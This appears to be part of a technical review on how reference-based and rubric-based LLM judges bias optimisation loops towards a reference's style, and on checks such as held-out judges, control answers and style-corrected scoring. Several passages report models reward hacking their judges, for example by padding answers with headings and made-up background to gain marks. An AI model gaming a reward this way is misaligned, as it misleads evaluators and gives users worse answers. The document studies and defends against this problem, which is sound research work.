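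Overlap with the references' phrasing is harder to interpret, since a correct answer has to share some words with its reference. Zubaer and colleagues dealt with this when they checked whether models had memorised the solutions to their German law cases. They found the longest run of words that each essay shared with its own reference solution and with the solutions to four other cases. The median was seven words for the essay's own solution and five for the others, so most of the overlap was ordinary legal phrasing.

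An output's overlap with references for other questions is more useful for detecting style convergence than its overlap with its own reference. If the overlap with other questions' references rises during a run, shared content can't be the reason, because the texts answer different questions. Comparing the outputs with another author's texts as well would show whether they are moving towards the reference author in particular.

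A widening gap between the training judge's scores and a held-out judge's is another warning sign. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check its answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked answers against the same rubrics, but its scores weren't used in training. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, a more accurate judge, used for training instead, the equivalent share stayed between 15% and 21%.

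A held-out judge that uses the loop's rubric will share the rubric's faults. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, and the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubrics, it rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel is made up of models, so its ratings without the rubrics could also be wrong, but a reversal that large is a good reason to stop and read the outputs. A team whose judge uses references can make the same check by having the held-out judge score with and without them.

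Running three large judges at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs less, because it uses only the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Across four runs, this signal closely tracked the panel's rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and both stopped improving at about the same time. However, the signal can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric.

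### Control answers

Before starting a loop, a team can test its judge on answers whose correct marks it already knows. On GPBam, Zubaer and colleagues' judges gave full marks to the reference solutions, and 0 both to solutions to the wrong case and to a restatement of the case's facts.

Grading the solution to a different case partly tests whether the judges reward style. That solution was expert legal writing with the right structure and plenty of citations, but it received no marks, so style alone isn't enough to score with these judges. Zubaer and colleagues call these controls the easy case, because a judge that can see the reference needs no legal judgement to detect that an essay answers a different question.

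Three more controls would show more about how a judge responds to style:

| Control answer | Mark from a judge that scores only content |
|---|---|
| The reference's content in another style | Full marks |
| The reference with its main facts changed | Low |
| The loop's own output for a different question | Lowest |

The team needs to repeat the first two only when it changes the judge or its prompt. It should repeat the last one every few rounds because the outputs keep changing. That control might have exposed Su's model, which learned to gain marks for factual answers by adding headings and made-up background.

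### Reading an optimised prompt

Prompt optimisation puts most of what it learns into words, whereas training stores it in billions of numbers that nobody can read. A person can therefore check an optimised prompt for instructions that do more to raise the judge's score than to help the user.

Suppose the customer-service team's best prompt, which scored 7.9, tells the assistant to compliment the customer's question, use a heading for each step and give the refund deadline first. The first two instructions describe the style of the stronger model that wrote the references, while the third may help customers. The team can delete the first two and run the test questions again. If the average drops to 7.2 and readers find the answers no worse, 0.7 of the 1.1 points gained came from matching that style.

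The prompts tuned to a strict judge of legal answers were easy to read in this way because their long lists of prohibitions reflected that judge's negative feedback.

Reading a prompt doesn't always reveal the style it will produce. Sample answers or a list of recommended phrases can pass on a style that no instruction mentions, and the model may already have habits that the prompt doesn't mention, such as opening with a compliment. If a model has already been through reinforcement learning, a team can inspect it by optimising a prompt that makes the version from before that training behave the same way, although some learned behaviour may be hard to put into words.

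### Human writers and several authors

References by many different people are less likely to share a style than references by one model. Each reference still pulls the answer to its own question towards its style, but the styles differ, so their effects partly cancel out. If one person wrote all the references, that person's style would be as consistent a target as a model's.

The evidence from inside optimisation loops is indirect. In Chang and colleagues' BLEU training, the best references came from a partly human-written collection, but the researchers didn't test the human-written part separately. On fixed outputs, a human reference can make scoring worse. In *REVISEVAL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rated endings for short stories. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.24 without a reference, but at only 0.18 with a human-written ending as the reference.

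Human references are also expensive. The finance analysts in *No Free Labels* wrote about one reference per hour, a rate at which Shi and colleagues' 60,000 instructions would take 60,000 hours. Generating those references with DeepSeek-V3 cost about 40 dollars. Everyday requests take less time than finance problems, but most teams could still afford human references only for a held-out test.

Using references by several authors for each question takes fewer resources. In theory, it preserves more than one style only if the scorer compares each output with its closest reference. The content reward of Jiang and colleagues works this way, and their trained model averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks with three references per question and 30.7 with one. But GPT-4o-mini had rewritten all the answers in their dataset, so the references probably shared a style. These results suggest that extra references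 don't reduce quality, but they don't show whether the extra references kept the outputs more varied.

### References rewritten to fit the output

Zhang and colleagues' method, RevisEval, gives each output its own reference. A model revises the output to improve it, and the judge then scores the original against the revision. To compare two outputs, the method picks one at random to revise and uses the other for guidance.

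In one example, two assistants were asked to classify the words "happy" and "joyful". The first answered "Emotions", and the second answered "Happy -> Emotions", which leaves out "joyful". The reference was GPT-4's own answer, which called the words synonyms. The judge criticised both assistants for not mentioning synonyms and chose the incomplete answer. When the reference was revised to "Emotions", the judge correctly chose the first answer.

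The table shows how often GPT-4's choices matched human ones on three sets of answer pairs.

| What GPT-4 had | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| No reference, majority of three runs | 81.2% | 71.9% | 74.9% |
| Its own answer as the reference | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| A revised output as the reference | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |

The gains over the alternatives are modest, but extra computation alone doesn't explain them, since three runs without a reference did worse than one revision and one judgment. Revised references also removed the harm in story scoring, where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.25. On LLMBar, GPT-4's own answer did slightly better, perhaps because those requests allow less variation.

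All these tests used fixed outputs. In an optimisation loop, the method should weaken the pull towards any one text, because the reference changes with the output, but the reviser's preferences would still affect the scores. If the reviser adds headings to everything, an answer that already has headings will need less revision and may score higher. The loop would then drift towards outputs that the reviser changes least.

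RevisEval also needs more computation in a loop, because it must produce 16 revisions for 16 drafts of an answer, while an ordinary reference serves them all. Each draft would also be judged against a different standard. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn about this for rubrics in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, because separate standards create score differences unrelated to quality.

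### Facts or a rubric in place of the reference

A judge that sees only a list of criteria, or rubric, can't reward the reference's phrasing directly. To test how well such rubrics work in training, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical prompts with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

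| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Turning the reference into a rubric added 4.2 points. The paper also claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly beat marking with a reference, but the scores, 32.0% and 31.7%, are too close to support that. The test may also favour rubrics, because HealthBench scores answers with checklists and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The researchers didn't measure whether the outputs' style changed less with rubrics.

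A rubric can also carry over the reference's choices. One of Gunjal and colleagues' examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate 780 units and recommends starting with about 150. Its rubric has separate criteria for using the formula, showing the calculation, interpreting the patient's base deficit and mentioning other readings. An answer that gave the right dose and explained why a full correction is dangerous would earn only 9 of the 22 points. If the judge applied every criterion strictly, the reference itself would fail one because it omits two of the required readings.

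Scoring each reference with its own rubric is therefore a useful control. Jiang and colleagues similarly discarded questions whose reference scored below 0.7 on both their content and style rewards. This catches criteria that don't fit the reference, but not omissions from it. If the reference for the letter to Sam about his dog has no phone number, the rubric won't reward one, and the reference will still get full marks.

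A model-written rubric can penalise the better answer. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a question lacked information needed for a calculation. The human rubric rewarded asking for the missing information, but the model's rubric required a numerical result, so it favoured an answer that had invented a rate of 3%.

*RubricHub* (2026) addresses this by merging rubrics from several models, with criteria based on reference answers, and claims that merging eliminates single-source bias. But Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub's rubrics in the training runs that made answers longer and less accurate. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable. During training, the share of "contains" criteria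 that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Rubrics from different models can evidently share a bias towards listing what to include, and combining them doesn't correct it.

Adding criteria about what to avoid may not be enough to stop a model from converging on a reference's style. When Gunjal and colleagues removed such criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain.

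Looking at real outputs while writing the rubric may work better. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares alternative responses to decide which criteria to keep. Accuracy generally fell on pairs where the better answer was concise and the worse one was longer or used markdown, but it fell less with this method than with rubrics written directly.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tests each criterion on answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and deletes the criterion if the weaker model passes it clearly more often. On HealthBench, a model trained with the resulting rubrics did 4.5% better than one trained with rubrics from the strongest rival method. However, this filter would keep a criterion that demands headings if the stronger model uses more of them. Testing each criterion on the same content written in two styles would catch such criteria.

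Hong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a rubric can help a model learn from reference solutions in an optimisation loop without imitating them. For each maths problem, a model compared four solutions by a stronger teacher with the student's current attempts, then wrote 4 to 12 criteria that applied to all the attempts. It used several teacher solutions because criteria based on only one would favour that solution's particular method. The judge then checked each attempt against the criteria without seeing the teacher's text.

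With this reward, the student solved 63.3% of the problems in a 2024 competition, up from 24.2%. A student trained on the same teacher's word probabilities solved 47.9%. As the rubric-trained student improved, the teacher assigned lower probabilities to its solutions, so the student can't have been just copying the teacher's wording. The result may not hold for letters, though, because they have no correct answer on which to base the criteria, as maths problems do.

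A team can avoid the reference by drawing criteria from the request. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that turn an instruction's explicit requirements into items a judge can check. For the letter, a judge would check that it is short, addresses Sam and concerns the dog's noise at night. Such a rubric can't carry over a reference's style, but it also lacks any facts the user didn't know to ask for.

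### The judge's instructions and examples

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge that the reference is only one acceptable answer. The prompt might add that the judge shouldn't take off marks for a different length or layout, or for leaving out something the request doesn't need. GPBam's prompt has a narrower instruction to credit departures from the reference solution only if they are legally sound. Gunjal and colleagues used a prompt that describes the reference as "not necessarily exhaustive".

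Neither study compared its wording with a prompt that lacked it, so the benefit is unknown. Wording can matter, since Shi and colleagues gained about five points of accuracy on fixed outputs by changing the instructions for using a reference. A team can test the extra sentence on its own judge in an afternoon by rewriting the reference in another style, keeping its content, and scoring the result with and without that sentence in the prompt.

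Any scored examples in the judge's prompt should have balanced verdicts and varied styles. Including a good answer in plain prose and a bad one with neat headings would make it harder for the judge to associate layout with quality. Drawing new examples every round also keeps any single example from becoming a fixed target. The evidence for both practices comes mainly from Ahmad and colleagues' tests of how examples change a judge's verdicts, which involved no optimisation loop.

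Redrawing the examples can raise or lower all the scores. The judge prompt should therefore use the same examples for all drafts of the same answer, for the reason Hong and colleagues give for sharing a rubric. To compare one round with the next, the team also needs a separate judge prompt whose examples don't change.

### Style-controlled scoring

Instead of changing the judge, a team can estimate how much a style feature affects its verdicts and subtract that effect. For pairwise judging, a simple model is

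$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = q + \beta\,d$$

where p is the probability that the new answer wins, d is the difference in the style feature, β is the judge's preference for that feature, and q is what remains. Setting d to zero gives the win rate that the model predicts for answers of equal style.

Suppose a new model beats the old one 60% of the time, with answers that are 100 words longer. When two answers have the same content, the judge prefers one that is 100 words longer 55% of the time. The log-odds of these two rates are 0.41 and 0.20. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.21, which corresponds to a corrected win rate of about 55%, so about half of the apparent advantage came from length.

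The same-content pairs matter because longer answers often contain more useful facts, so if the team estimated β from ordinary answers, the correction would remove some real quality. To correct for convergence on a reference, the feature should be closeness to the reference's length or layout, because a correction for length alone would miss a loop that shortens its answers to match a short reference.

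Jiang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate to evaluate their finished models. Using a corrected score as the reward would be riskier, because optimisation could shift to a feature the team hadn't measured, such as tone. The judge's preference may also change as the outputs change, so the team would have to re-estimate β every few rounds.
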